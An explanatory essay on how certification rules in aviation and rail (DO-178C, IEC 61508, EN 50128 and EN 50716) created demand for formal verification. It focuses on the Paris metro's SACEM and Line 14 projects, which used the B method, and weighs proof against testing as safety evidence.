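# How safety certification created demand for formal verification in aviation and rail, and whether it could do so for AI

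## How aircraft and train software is approved, and what formal proof adds

Safety certification is how an authority, sometimes relying on an independent assessor's report, decides whether an aircraft, a train or another hazardous machine may enter service. Once computers began operating flight controls and train brakes, certification had to cover software too. Developers gather most of the evidence by reviewing and testing the software. Some also use formal methods, which analyze a mathematical model of a system to establish properties of the system for all the inputs the model covers. Airbus and the Paris transport operator RATP have put software into service with proofs replacing some of the tests. Their experience is relevant to whether a safety rule could make proof worth paying for in artificial intelligence (AI).

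### Who can refuse

An airliner cannot carry passengers for an airline until a government body has approved its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this approval, called a type certificate, in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the EU. Both judge the design against legal requirements. The main American provision for on-board systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable.

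That law does not specify how to write software. Developers instead use DO-178C, a standard that engineers from industry and government wrote in a committee of RTCA, a US non-profit. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance with the law but states that it is not the only way. EASA takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the product in question. A company that departs from the standard therefore has to make an additional case to its regulator, which is a good reason to follow the standard.

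The authority's engineers, or people it designates, examine the evidence. Customers can also refuse a product, but only as a commercial decision. Airbus can reject a supplier's flight computer, and an airline can decline to buy the aircraft.

In rail, more organisations share these powers. A national safety authority or the European Union Agency for Railways authorises main-line vehicles in the EU. Most metros fall outside that system, and national or local law determines who approves them. An independent safety assessor reports on whether the supplier's evidence meets the standards set by CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation. The assessor usually has no legal power to open or close a line, but an authority or operator would need a strong reason to go ahead despite a negative report. The operator writes the contract and can demand more than any standard requires,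 as RATP did for Line 14 of the Paris metro.

### How strict the process has to be

Engineers put more effort into a brake controller than a reading light. In aviation, they first work out what would happen if a function failed, and the severity of the worst outcome sets the Development Assurance Level (DAL) of its software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety. Software that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner is typically Level A, because a wrong command could destroy the aircraft.

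Rail and many other industries use Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A SIL applies to a safety function, and the software that performs the function has the same level. For example, applying the emergency brake when a train exceeds its permitted speed is commonly a SIL 4 function. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

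The SIL scale comes from IEC 61508, a standard for functional safety, which is safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission issued the standard in parts from 1998 to 2000. The first part (IEC 1998) set out a generic approach intended to help individual industries write their own standards. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler) traces the standard's roots to the process industries, such as chemicals and refining. The CENELEC railway standards adapt IEC 61508 to trains. Aviation's standards developed separately. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, appeared in 1992, six years before the first parts of IEC 61508.

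### From requirement to test

Developers of aircraft and train software follow much the same steps. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes the aviation version. Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code. A compiler translates the source code into object code, which runs on the machine. At each step, someone has to verify that the output agrees with the input.

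In a much simplified train controller, the system requirement is that the train must not exceed the speed limit in force. The high-level requirement is that the software must never send the motors a target speed above the limit. A low-level requirement is that the software must output the limit if the driver requests more than the limit, and otherwise output the requested speed. The source code is a single "if" statement with two branches.

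Testers run the object code on chosen inputs. With a limit of 60, a request of 80 should give 60 and a request of 50 should give 50. Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. These two tests exercise both branches, so coverage is complete by the simplest measures. But if each input is a 16-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and the testers have tried two. A fast computer could test every pair in this small example, but a real controller has too many combinations to test because it has dozens of inputs and its output also depends on earlier ones.

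*Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) puts verification and validation at more than half the cost of developing critical software, so any method that replaces part of that work could save a lot of money.

### Three ways to cover every case

For certification purposes, Brown and colleagues count an analysis as formal only if it is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. They sort the methods into three families, which differ considerably in what the engineer has to do.

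Formal proof, also called deductive verification, is a checked logical argument that software meets a written specification. Suppose the specification of the train function is that the output never exceeds the limit. If the request is above the limit, the function outputs the limit. Otherwise it outputs the request, which is at most the limit. This argument covers all 4.3 billion pairs without running the function on any of them. The engineer has to supply the specification, and it is easy to get wrong. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy this one, but the train would never move. A better specification adds that the output must equal the request whenever the request is within the limit. For larger programs the engineer must also state what stays true each time a loop repeats, and often has to guide the proof tool by hand. Brown and colleagues note that constructing a proof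 can be difficult or even impossible, but checking a finished one by machine is usually trivial.

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a property ever fails. A simple model of a train might have it moving or stopped, with its doors open or closed, which gives four combinations. The property to check is that the train never moves with its doors open. The tool starts from "stopped, closed" and follows every permitted step. If the rules let the train start while the doors are opening, the tool finds the forbidden state and prints the steps that led there. The engineer needs a model and a precisely stated property, but does not have to write a proof. Each added on-off variable can double the number of states, so a realistic model may be too large for the tool to handle. Railway researchers have still favoured the technique. *A History of Formal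 Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appears in roughly half of the studies in the field.

Abstract interpretation requires the least work from the engineer. It analyses a program automatically by over-approximating what the program can do, so it misses no error of the kind it checks for but may raise false alarms. For example, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a controller may need to square a speed and store the result in a 16-bit signed number, which holds values up to 32,767. Given that the speed lies between 0 and 150, the tool computes that its square lies between 0 and 22,500 and reports that no overflow can occur. False alarms arise when the computed range is too wide. If x lies between 0 and 10, a simple analyser that treats the two x's in x − x + 1 as independent computes a range of −9 to 11. It then warns of a division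 by zero if the program divides by this expression, although the result is always 1. The engineer supplies the input ranges and sorts the real alarms from the false ones, but has little to specify, because each tool checks a fixed property, such as whether a number can overflow or how much memory the program can use. For the same reason, the tool cannot check whether the program meets its requirements.

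### Why testing cannot reach the target

Testing also has a statistical weakness. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why such a strict target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of causing such a failure at least once, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

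Software that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of surviving t hours of testing without a failure. To be 99% confident that a program's true failure rate is below λ, testers must run it without a failure until that probability falls to 1%, which takes 4.6/λ hours. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same rule for the SIL targets.

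| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Where the target applies | Failure-free hours needed (99% confidence) | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | 460,000 | 53 |
| below 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | 4.6 million | 525 |
| below 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | 46 million | 5,250 |
| below 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | 460 million | 52,500 |
| below 1 in 1 billion | catastrophic failures in airliners | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

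Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make testing practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

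They also ruled out two apparent solutions. The first is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions and combine their outputs by voting, as engineers do with duplicated hardware. The calculated reliability holds only if the versions fail independently. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

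A large fleet accumulates hours in service quickly, and Ladkin and Littlewood accept those hours as evidence in principle. But they warn that past hours count only if the software's future inputs follow the same distribution as its past inputs, which is very hard to establish. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

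Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, grants that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics requires, but questions whether software has to be that reliable. Other safeguards may stop a failure from becoming an accident, and engineers correct faults that show up in service. This is a fair point about total harm over a system's life, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether to approve the system before it carries passengers.

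Standards committees have responded by asking for a rigorous process instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation figure of one in a billion formally excludes software faults. DO-178C instead sets objectives for how people develop and check the software. IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each SIL, but Ladkin and Littlewood observe that it does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves that rate. It recommends development methods, more strongly at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this a reasonable way to get good software but found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. They also complained that nobody was systematically recording how often properties "proved" by formal methods later turned out to be false.

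A proof is evidence that certain faults are absent, regardless of how many hours the program has run, but it does not supply the missing failure rate either. It applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, so if that description is wrong, the proof may be valid and the train still unsafe. A proof can still be used as evidence under a process-based standard if the authority or assessor agrees to accept it.

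### The order of events

The Paris metro and Airbus were both using proof before the standards that now cover it were in place.

- 1992: RTCA publishes DO-178B, which mentions formal methods briefly as a possible alternative to the usual checks.
- 1998: Line 14 opens in Paris without drivers. Its developers had proved the safety-critical software with the B method, which refines a proved specification step by step into code.
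- 2001: CENELEC's EN 50128, the standard for railway signalling software, comes into force. Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods "mandatory" under it at the highest levels, but the actual grade is "highly recommended", and a developer may leave such a technique out by recording a reason for the alternative.
- 2002: Airbus adopts unit proof, replacing tests of single functions with proofs that each function meets its contract.
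- December 2011: RTCA completes DO-178C together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods.
- 2023: CENELEC publishes EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128.

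## How the Paris operator came to require proof for Line 14

RATP turned to proof after testing missed dangerous faults in SACEM, its first computerised train-protection system. SACEM was for line A of the RER, the express railway that crosses Paris and its suburbs. By the 1980s the line was full and RATP wanted to run its trains closer together. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, describes this as incompatible with traditional signalling. SACEM's computers, on the trains and beside the track, supervised each train's speed and its distance from the train ahead, and applied the emergency brake if necessary.

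### Faults that the tests had missed

Development of the software began in 1977 and produced about 60,000 lines of code. According to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), the software had already completed validation when trials on the line showed unsafe behaviour. A small group of experts, including the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, then wrote a formal specification for the existing code and worked through the mathematical proof by hand. This exposed further safety faults that the test campaigns had not revealed.

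RATP's own staff give different counts of the unsafe errors in SACEM. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports ten unsafe bugs. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) reports more than ten unsafe scenarios, and the slides *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) report about 20. One bug can cause several unsafe scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. The two later sources both say that the unsafe scenarios had been corrected by the time SACEM entered passenger service in 1989.

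The comparison between proof and testing was unfair, because the experts examined a program that testers had already worked on, and a second careful review of any kind might have found some of the same faults. But validation was supposed to be over, and RATP had no way of knowing how many faults were left. Chartier lists two problems that SACEM exposed: the specifications, written in ordinary language, were ambiguous and incomplete, and nobody could be certain that the functional tests were sufficient.

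### RATP pays for a tool, then requires its use

Proving a finished program by hand relies on a few experts, and it finds mistakes late, when they are expensive to fix. Abrial's next invention, the B method, makes proof part of writing the program. The method needed industrial software to support it, and in 1993 RATP began funding a toolkit called Atelier B. Partners in the project included the national railway SNCF, the transport research institute INRETS and the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom. CLEARSY, the company that now distributes the tool, acknowledges in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that Atelier B would not exist without RATP. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) also traces the railway industry's early use of B to the difficulties with SACEM and to the money that RATP, SNCF and INRETS then invested.

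RATP's next big project was the driverless Line 14, also known as METEOR. Matra Transport International, later part of Siemens, won the work. Bonvoisin writes that in 1995 RATP imposed the B method on Matra for the train-protection software. Dmitrieva likewise writes that RATP "forces its supplier" to use a method that allows formal proof.

RATP's demand for proof came through its contract, not from a railway standard. Line 14 opened in October 1998, more than two years before EN 50128 came into force. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, who work for CLEARSY, write in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that, in their experience, industry has little interest in formal methods unless a standard or a customer requires them, or they make some process about ten times faster. They put Line 14 among the cases where the customer required them.

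RATP was an unusual customer. It would run the line for decades and have to deal with the consequences of any collision, so it had more reason than Matra to pay for safety that passengers could not see. Since about 1990 it had also employed its own software assessors, who could judge what a supplier delivered. It had helped pay for the tool before requiring anyone to use it, so Matra did not have to pay the whole cost of making the method practical.

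### How the B method works

Development in B starts with an abstract machine, a specification written in logic and set theory. The machine has variables that record the system's state, an invariant they must always satisfy, and operations that change them.

Consider a machine that follows one train along a track. The variable p is the train's position in metres. The variable L is the limit of its movement authority, the point it must not pass. The invariant is p ≤ L. An operation called move(d) advances the train by d metres:

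- Precondition: p + d ≤ L
- Effect: p becomes p + d

The tool reads the machine and generates proof obligations, the logical statements that someone has to prove before the software is acceptable. One obligation is that the invariant holds at the start, which is easy if p and L are both zero. Each operation then has an obligation of its own: if the invariant and the precondition are true beforehand, the invariant must be true afterwards. To express "afterwards", the tool takes the invariant and replaces p with its new value, p + d. For move(d), this gives:

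If p ≤ L and p + d ≤ L, then p + d ≤ L.

The conclusion is one of the assumptions, so the proof is immediate, and it covers every possible position, limit and distance. Without the precondition, the obligation would be:

If p ≤ L, then p + d ≤ L.

This is false. With p = 90, L = 100 and d = 20, the train starts within its limit and ends at 110, ten metres beyond it. No proof exists, so the obligation stays open and the developer has to investigate. Sometimes a true obligation stays open because the automatic prover is too weak, in which case the developer guides the proof by hand.

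Because move is safe only when its precondition holds, every call to it must be proved to meet that precondition. Suppose a control operation receives a request to advance q metres. It can call move(q) if p + q ≤ L, and otherwise call move(L − p). The tool generates a proof obligation for each call. The first follows from the "if" condition, and the second holds because p + (L − p) = L. Real software also has to allow for the distance a train needs to stop, so it calculates a braking curve and applies the emergency brake well before the limit.

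Proof also forces developers to deal with awkward cases. If another operation can change the limit, they must prove that the new limit is not behind the train. Cutting L from 100 to 80 while the train is at 90 would break the invariant. The developers cannot complete the proof until they decide what should happen when the system withdraws permission for track that the train has already entered.

Developers then replace the abstract machine with versions closer to a program, a process called refinement. Suppose the program needs only m, the distance left before the limit. Developers define m = L − p and replace "p becomes p + d" with "m becomes m − d". The new obligation is to prove that the two descriptions still agree after the move, which they do because L − (p + d) = (L − p) − d = m − d. The precondition is now d ≤ m, and the invariant is m ≥ 0. Each further refinement must agree with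 the one before it in the same way, so a property proved of the specification also holds for the last version. That version is written in B0, a restricted part of the language that a translator can convert directly into a conventional programming language such as Ada.

Developers of real systems write B in much the same style. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) shows extracts from the software for an airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris. The abstract machine has a set of occupied blocks (stretches of track), which the refinement represents as a table with one true-or-false entry per block. The safety property is that any block the detectors imply is occupied must be in the set. This allows the software to treat an empty block as occupied, which delays a train, but never to treat an occupied block as empty.

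### What Matra proved

On Line 14, the counterpart of L is called a target, a physical point that a train must not pass (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000, *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*). Trackside computers calculate targets and send them to the trains, and on-board computers report where the trains are. The line also had to accommodate trains with drivers and no on-board equipment, so the software had to combine data from track sensors, reports from trains and its own record from the previous cycle to work out which blocks were occupied.

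Matra wrote 1,150 B components for Line 14, and the tool generated 27,800 proof obligations, all of which were eventually proved. Boulanger and Gallardo say the B text was about 115,000 lines long, while Lecomte and colleagues say "over 110,000". The translator produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Some accounts give 150,000, but Boulanger and Gallardo explain that their figure of 150,000 includes data as well as code.

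The automatic prover proved more than 90% of the obligations. Ter Beek and colleagues report that 8.1% needed manual proof, which comes to about 2,250 proofs. That is a lot of work for specialists, but the experts on SACEM had no tool at all.

### Protecting the program from the hardware

Even if a program is proved correct, the chip that runs it can still make errors. For example, an electrical disturbance could flip a single bit and change a stored position of 90 metres to 26. The software would then place the train 64 metres behind its true position and could let it run past its limit.

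Line 14 used a coded processor to deal with this, a technique that RATP had already used on SACEM. The computer stores every number with a code that it can check against the value. Part of the code is a remainder. Suppose the code is just the remainder after division by 7. Both 90 and 20 have remainder 6. The computer adds the values to get 110, and separately adds the remainders to get 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. The remainder of 110 is also 5, so the value and the code agree. If a flipped bit had turned the answer into 46, the remainder would be 4, which would reveal the error. Dividing by 7 would miss about one random error in seven, so a practical code uses a much larger number.

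Remainders alone would not reveal that the processor had fetched the wrong variable, because that variable's value and remainder would agree. The code also includes a signature for each variable and a date, which exposes values that the computer failed to update. Chartier describes a tool that uses the source code to calculate in advance the signature a correct run must produce. A separate controller compares this with the actual signature and puts the system into a safe state if they differ.

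The same comparison can expose a compiler's mistakes, so RATP did not need special evidence that the compiler was trustworthy. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of one failure in a trillion hours for the processor, or one in a billion hours once communication between train and track is included. The second figure is ten times better than SIL 4 requires. But a coded processor can only check that the computer is running the program faithfully, so the signatures would still match if the program itself were wrong.

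### The tests that Matra dropped and RATP kept

Developers normally test individual modules, then groups of modules together (integration tests), then complete functions. Matra did only the function tests. Chartier equates the proof obligations with "exhaustive testing" because they cover all the inputs, while module and integration tests would have covered only a sample. Ter Beek and colleagues say that some integration tests remained, but Chartier, Dmitrieva, and Boulanger and Gallardo all say that they were eliminated.

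RATP did not accept Matra's proofs as sufficient. Its policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. Boulanger and Gallardo describe how RATP's team studied the specifications, listed the safety properties and built its own model of each function. The team used these models to design tests and judge the results, and ran the tests on the real equipment connected to a simulator of the line.

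RATP also checked the data that described the track and trains. A Matra tool had converted this data into the form the software needed. RATP ran the conversion in reverse and compared the result with the original, which uncovered a great many errors.

Altogether, RATP ran more than 5,000 tests. Its team made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, counted over several versions and three applications. Boulanger and Gallardo say every safety-critical anomaly had been corrected by the final release.

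These numbers are hard to reconcile with the best-known claim about Line 14. Lecomte and colleagues state that nobody detected any bugs after the proof was complete, in functional validation, integration, on-site testing or passenger service. Both accounts could be true if "bug" has a narrow meaning. Some anomalies may have come from a wrong requirement that the code implemented correctly, from code written without B, or from an early version whose proof was unfinished. Boulanger and Gallardo do not sort the 110 anomalies by cause or date, so it is impossible to tell. Because RATP's validation did find problems with the software, the claim can mean at most that nobody caught the finished code departing from its proved specification.

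The software's reported service record is also excellent. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification since the line opened, and CLEARSY now advertises more than 25 years of reliability. But these statements come from the operator that chose the method and the company that sells the tool, and neither supplies a fault log that an outsider could check.

Even a perfect record would be weak statistical evidence. Line 14 had 19 trains, according to *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2007), by the Siemens engineer Dollé. If they had all run day and night from 1998 to 2016, they would have run for about three million hours in total. That many hours without a dangerous failure would show with 99% confidence that the on-board software fails dangerously less than about 1.5 times per million hours, which is enough only for SIL 1.

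The operating record also does not show how much B contributed to Line 14's safety. Bonvoisin reports that SACEM, too, showed no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation, although its developers wrote it in a conventional language and proved it by hand afterwards. Both SACEM and the Line 14 system also had coded processors and a customer that kept looking for faults. Proof found faults in SACEM before the trains ran, which is stronger evidence of its value than either system's operating record.

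### From Paris to Roissy and New York

Matra's successor, Siemens, continued to use B when other customers ordered similar systems. The first part of the Roissy shuttle, which serves Charles de Gaulle airport, opened in April 2007. CLEARSY, a subcontractor, wrote the safety software for the shuttle's trackside computers, as it describes in *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*.

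The main technical advance since Line 14 was automatic refinement. The developers used a tool that applied standard rules, such as the one for turning a set into a table, instead of writing every intermediate version by hand. According to the Atelier B slides, the tool produced 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The resulting code was about 10% less efficient, which the developers accepted because automatic refinement made development much cheaper. Only 3% of the proof obligations, about 1,400, needed interactive proof. That was fewer than on Line 14, even though there were over 50% more obligations in total.

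According to the slides, the abstract model took 55% of the effort and the concrete model 24%, with the rest going to preparation, management and finishing. Proof made up 29% of the work on the abstract model and 46% on the concrete one, or about 27% of the whole project. Another 18% went on analysing documents and asking questions about them. Working out what the software was supposed to do therefore took substantial effort, which better provers would not remove. The slides recommend the approach for procedural, logical software without floating-point numbers, the format computers normally use for calculations with fractions.

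New York's Canarsie line, which carries the L train, was a harder test. In November 1999, when Line 14 had been open for only 13 months, METRO Magazine's *New York Awards Communications-Based Train Control Contract* reported that a consortium led by Siemens and Matra had won a $135 million contract for a system based on Line 14's technology.

The Canarsie trains kept their drivers, but Dollé considers the system more complex than the Paris one. Siemens had to install it on an existing railway that ran all day and night, and had to use radio instead of the communication loop laid in Line 14's track. Trains also had to calculate their speed limits continuously instead of looking them up in tables. Dollé dates the start of service to 2006, while the operator MTA's page *CBTC* dates the installation to 2009.

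| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle (trackside software) | Canarsie line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 184,000 | 273,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 | 82,500 |
| Proved by hand | 8.1% | 3% | not reported |

Siemens did not use B for everything that mattered to safety in New York. Dollé's slides list low-level input and output, configuration files and the program's main loop as exceptions. The software that drove the motors and ordinary brakes was not safety-critical in this design, because the proved software could still apply the emergency brake if a train went too fast.

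Essamé and Dollé (2006) say in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that B costs no more than conventional methods, and less over the whole process from specification to validation. They were Siemens employees describing a Siemens product, and their summary gives no figures. Siemens's decision to adopt B for all its vital software is more persuasive, because it included systems for cities where RATP's contract had no force. Its competitor Alstom also used B to build a product, which Lecomte and colleagues say runs on more than 100 metros.

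This evidence is about companies that already had trained engineers, working tools and proved models to reuse, so it does not show that Matra would have saved money by choosing B for Line 14 on its own initiative. RATP and its partners had paid to develop the tool, and RATP's contract gave Matra a reason to learn how to use it. Siemens could then benefit from that learning on later projects.

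## What the railway standards require, and how buyers kept asking for proof

RATP contractually required Matra to use proof on Line 14. EN 50128, which came into force in 2001, strongly recommended proof at the strictest safety levels but also let suppliers reach those levels by testing and reviewing their software. Its successor, EN 50716, does the same. Buyers who wanted proof therefore had to keep asking for it, and competition rules limited how RATP could ask.

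### What the grades oblige people to do

IEC 61508 and the railway standards both contain tables of techniques, with a grade for each technique at each SIL. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which is the text of EN 50716, uses four grades:

- **Mandatory (M):** the supplier must use the technique.
- **Highly recommended (HR):** the supplier must either use the technique or record why it is using something else.
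- **Recommended (R):** the supplier may include the technique in a package with others, and does not have to explain leaving it out.
- **Not recommended (NR):** the supplier should avoid the technique, and must record its reasons for using it. One example is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves its functions onto whatever hardware still works after a fault.

A dash means CENELEC makes no recommendation either way. SIL 1 and SIL 2 have the same grades, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. A lighter set, called Basic Integrity, applies to software below SIL 1.

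From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor has to judge the software. The supplier or the customer can appoint the assessor, who may work for either but must be organisationally independent of the project team. The assessor can see all the project's documents and ask for more verification.

However, the assessor has less freedom over the choice of techniques. Several tables list approved combinations. If a supplier uses one, it does not have to justify leaving out other highly recommended techniques. The assessor must accept the combination as valid and check only that the supplier applied it correctly. If the supplier chooses a different set, it has to justify the choice, and the assessor may disagree. An approved combination therefore protects the supplier from learning late in a project that the assessor objects to its methods.

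IEC 61508 leaves more to the assessor. In a December 1997 draft of the first edition's software part, IEC (1997) asked developers to agree with the assessor on the reason for omitting any highly recommended technique. The draft made no recommendation on formal proof at SIL 1, recommended it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommended it only at SIL 4. For specification and design, it listed formal methods as an alternative to semi-formal ones, which use structured notations, such as state diagrams, that lack a complete mathematical definition. Developers had to use only one of the alternatives, even at SIL 4.

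The second edition (IEC, 2010) comes closer to requiring proof. One of its annexes ranks evidence by rigour, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors. Field trials and tests based on judgement rank lowest, tests with objective criteria, such as coverage measures, rank in the middle, and systematic reasoning that a property holds, such as formal proof, ranks highest. The annex suggests that developers aim for the highest rigour available at SIL 4, but it is only informative, so nobody has to follow it. The 61508 Association also tells assessors that developers may use alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard, if the assessor finds them appropriate.

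### Proof or static analysis

Proof of train software appears mainly in Table A.5 of EN 50716, which covers the checking of individual software components. These are its grades for SIL 1 to 4:

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | R | HR |
| Static analysis | HR | HR |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | HR | M |
| Metrics | R | R |
| Test coverage for code | HR | HR |
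| Performance testing | HR | HR |
| Interface testing | HR | HR |

At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques. Both include dynamic testing and coverage measurement, and they add either formal proof or static analysis. Static analysis means examining the software without running it, and the techniques listed for it include tracing control and data flow and holding design reviews. These can find many faults, but they do not have to prove that any property holds for all inputs.

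At SIL 1 and 2, the approved combinations are static analysis with coverage, or dynamic testing with coverage, and neither includes proof. A supplier that wanted to rely on proof instead would have to justify this to the assessor, so leaving proof out is the safest commercial choice at these levels.

The table below shows two ways to develop SIL 4 software under EN 50716. Both use an approved combination of techniques wherever the standard's relevant table provides one.

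| Stage | Route with proof | Route without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Plain-language description and a B specification | Plain-language description and state diagrams |
| Architecture | Defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology, modelling | Same |
| Design and code | Modelling in B, modular approach, well-defined components, coding standards | Modelling with state diagrams, otherwise the same |
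| Component checks | Formal proof, testing, coverage | Static analysis, testing, coverage |
| Integration | Functional and performance tests | Same |
| Whole program | Functional and performance tests | Same |

The two routes differ in their notation and in one entry under component checks, so on a plain reading, a supplier that uses proof can drop static analysis but still has to test. That is a poor bargain, because control-flow analysis and design reviews usually need much less specialist work than a proof. Proof becomes attractive only if it also replaces some of the tests.

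### Two misreadings

EN 50716 makes dynamic testing mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, but not proof. The older standard, EN 50128, highly recommended formal methods at those levels but did not forbid processes based entirely on tests, according to Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety.

Some tool vendors also tell customers that the duty now reaches SIL 1 and 2. This claim probably comes from Table A.17, on modelling, which gives formal methods an HR grade from SIL 1 upwards. But nine other techniques in the table have the same grade, including data flow diagrams and decision tables, and the supplier has to choose only one of the ten. The table also applies only to suppliers that have chosen modelling, and for design at SIL 1 and 2, CENELEC approves a combination of techniques that doesn't include it.

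The committee also acknowledged, in its description of formal methods, that engineers rarely examine a system's entire state space, except for critical components, because real systems are so complex. It wrote in the introduction that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety software, especially faults of specification and design.

EN 50716 is now the relevant standard for new projects. CENELEC gave its members until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Software developed under any version of EN 50128 can still count as compliant, so suppliers do not have to redo old work.

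### How B projects leave out unit tests

Matra dropped module and integration tests on Line 14 before EN 50128 existed. The standard's table on components now marks dynamic testing as mandatory ("M"), which a supplier that wants to drop those tests today would have to address.

A note in EN 50716 allows suppliers to reach the coverage targets for components while testing the integrated software or the whole program, and B projects usually rely on it. They can run functional tests on the complete program, measure which branches inside each component those tests exercise, and count the result as dynamic testing with coverage. The proof then supplies the evidence that each component meets its specification.

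Some branches are hard to reach this way. For example, a component may have a branch for when the system withdraws permission for track that a train has already entered. A unit test can call the component with inputs that trigger the branch, but a test of the whole program has to steer the simulated railway into that situation. For code that is impractical to test, EN 50716 calls for the supplier to demonstrate correctness by another suitable technique. It gives static analysis as an example, and a proof should serve at least as well.

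The project manager may also drop a development step if there is a justification and the validator, who has to authorise the software's release, agrees. An informative annex states that models can "reduce the need for certain activities, particularly when using formal proofs". It also allows checks normally made on the source code to be made on the model instead, if a tool generates the code and nobody edits or analyses it afterwards.

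The supplier then has to show that its tools are trustworthy. CENELEC generally puts provers in the class of tools that can miss a fault but cannot insert one. Code generators belong to a stricter class because a mistake in the generator can put a fault in the train's software. Suppliers can reduce the evidence they need for each tool by using two different tools for the same job.

All this is a good argument for omitting unit tests, but it isn't explicit permission. A specification and a report for component tests are highly recommended from SIL 1 upwards, so a supplier has to record its reasons for omitting them. An unconvinced assessor can ask for more testing. The savings from proof therefore depend partly on finding an assessor who understands it.

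### IEC defines what a proof should connect

The IEC tables are weak in a different way because they recommend "formal methods" without explaining what a developer should prove. In 2015, *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* pointed out that the 2010 edition did not require anyone to check safety requirements for consistency or completeness. The paper suggested adding this requirement and a separate technical specification on how to meet it with formal methods.

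The technical specification appeared nine years later as IEC TS 61508-3-2. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) concedes that a developer could use the methods recommended in 2010 and still produce software that fails while running. It also replaces the term "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques".

The main new idea is the assurance point, which consists of two items and a mathematically provable property that relates them. The items can be software, documents or one of each. For example, one item might be the specification of a braking function and the other its source code, with the property that the code meets the specification. Another assurance point could relate the source code to the compiled object code. An assessor could use a list of these points to see which steps between the requirements and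 the running program have a proof and which rely on other evidence.

The specification still does not require proof. It applies to software whose developers start from formal safety requirements, and it says that successfully using "some or all" of the assurance points gives reason for greater confidence. It also says that a complete proof may be too complex to write out in full and have an assessor check reliably.

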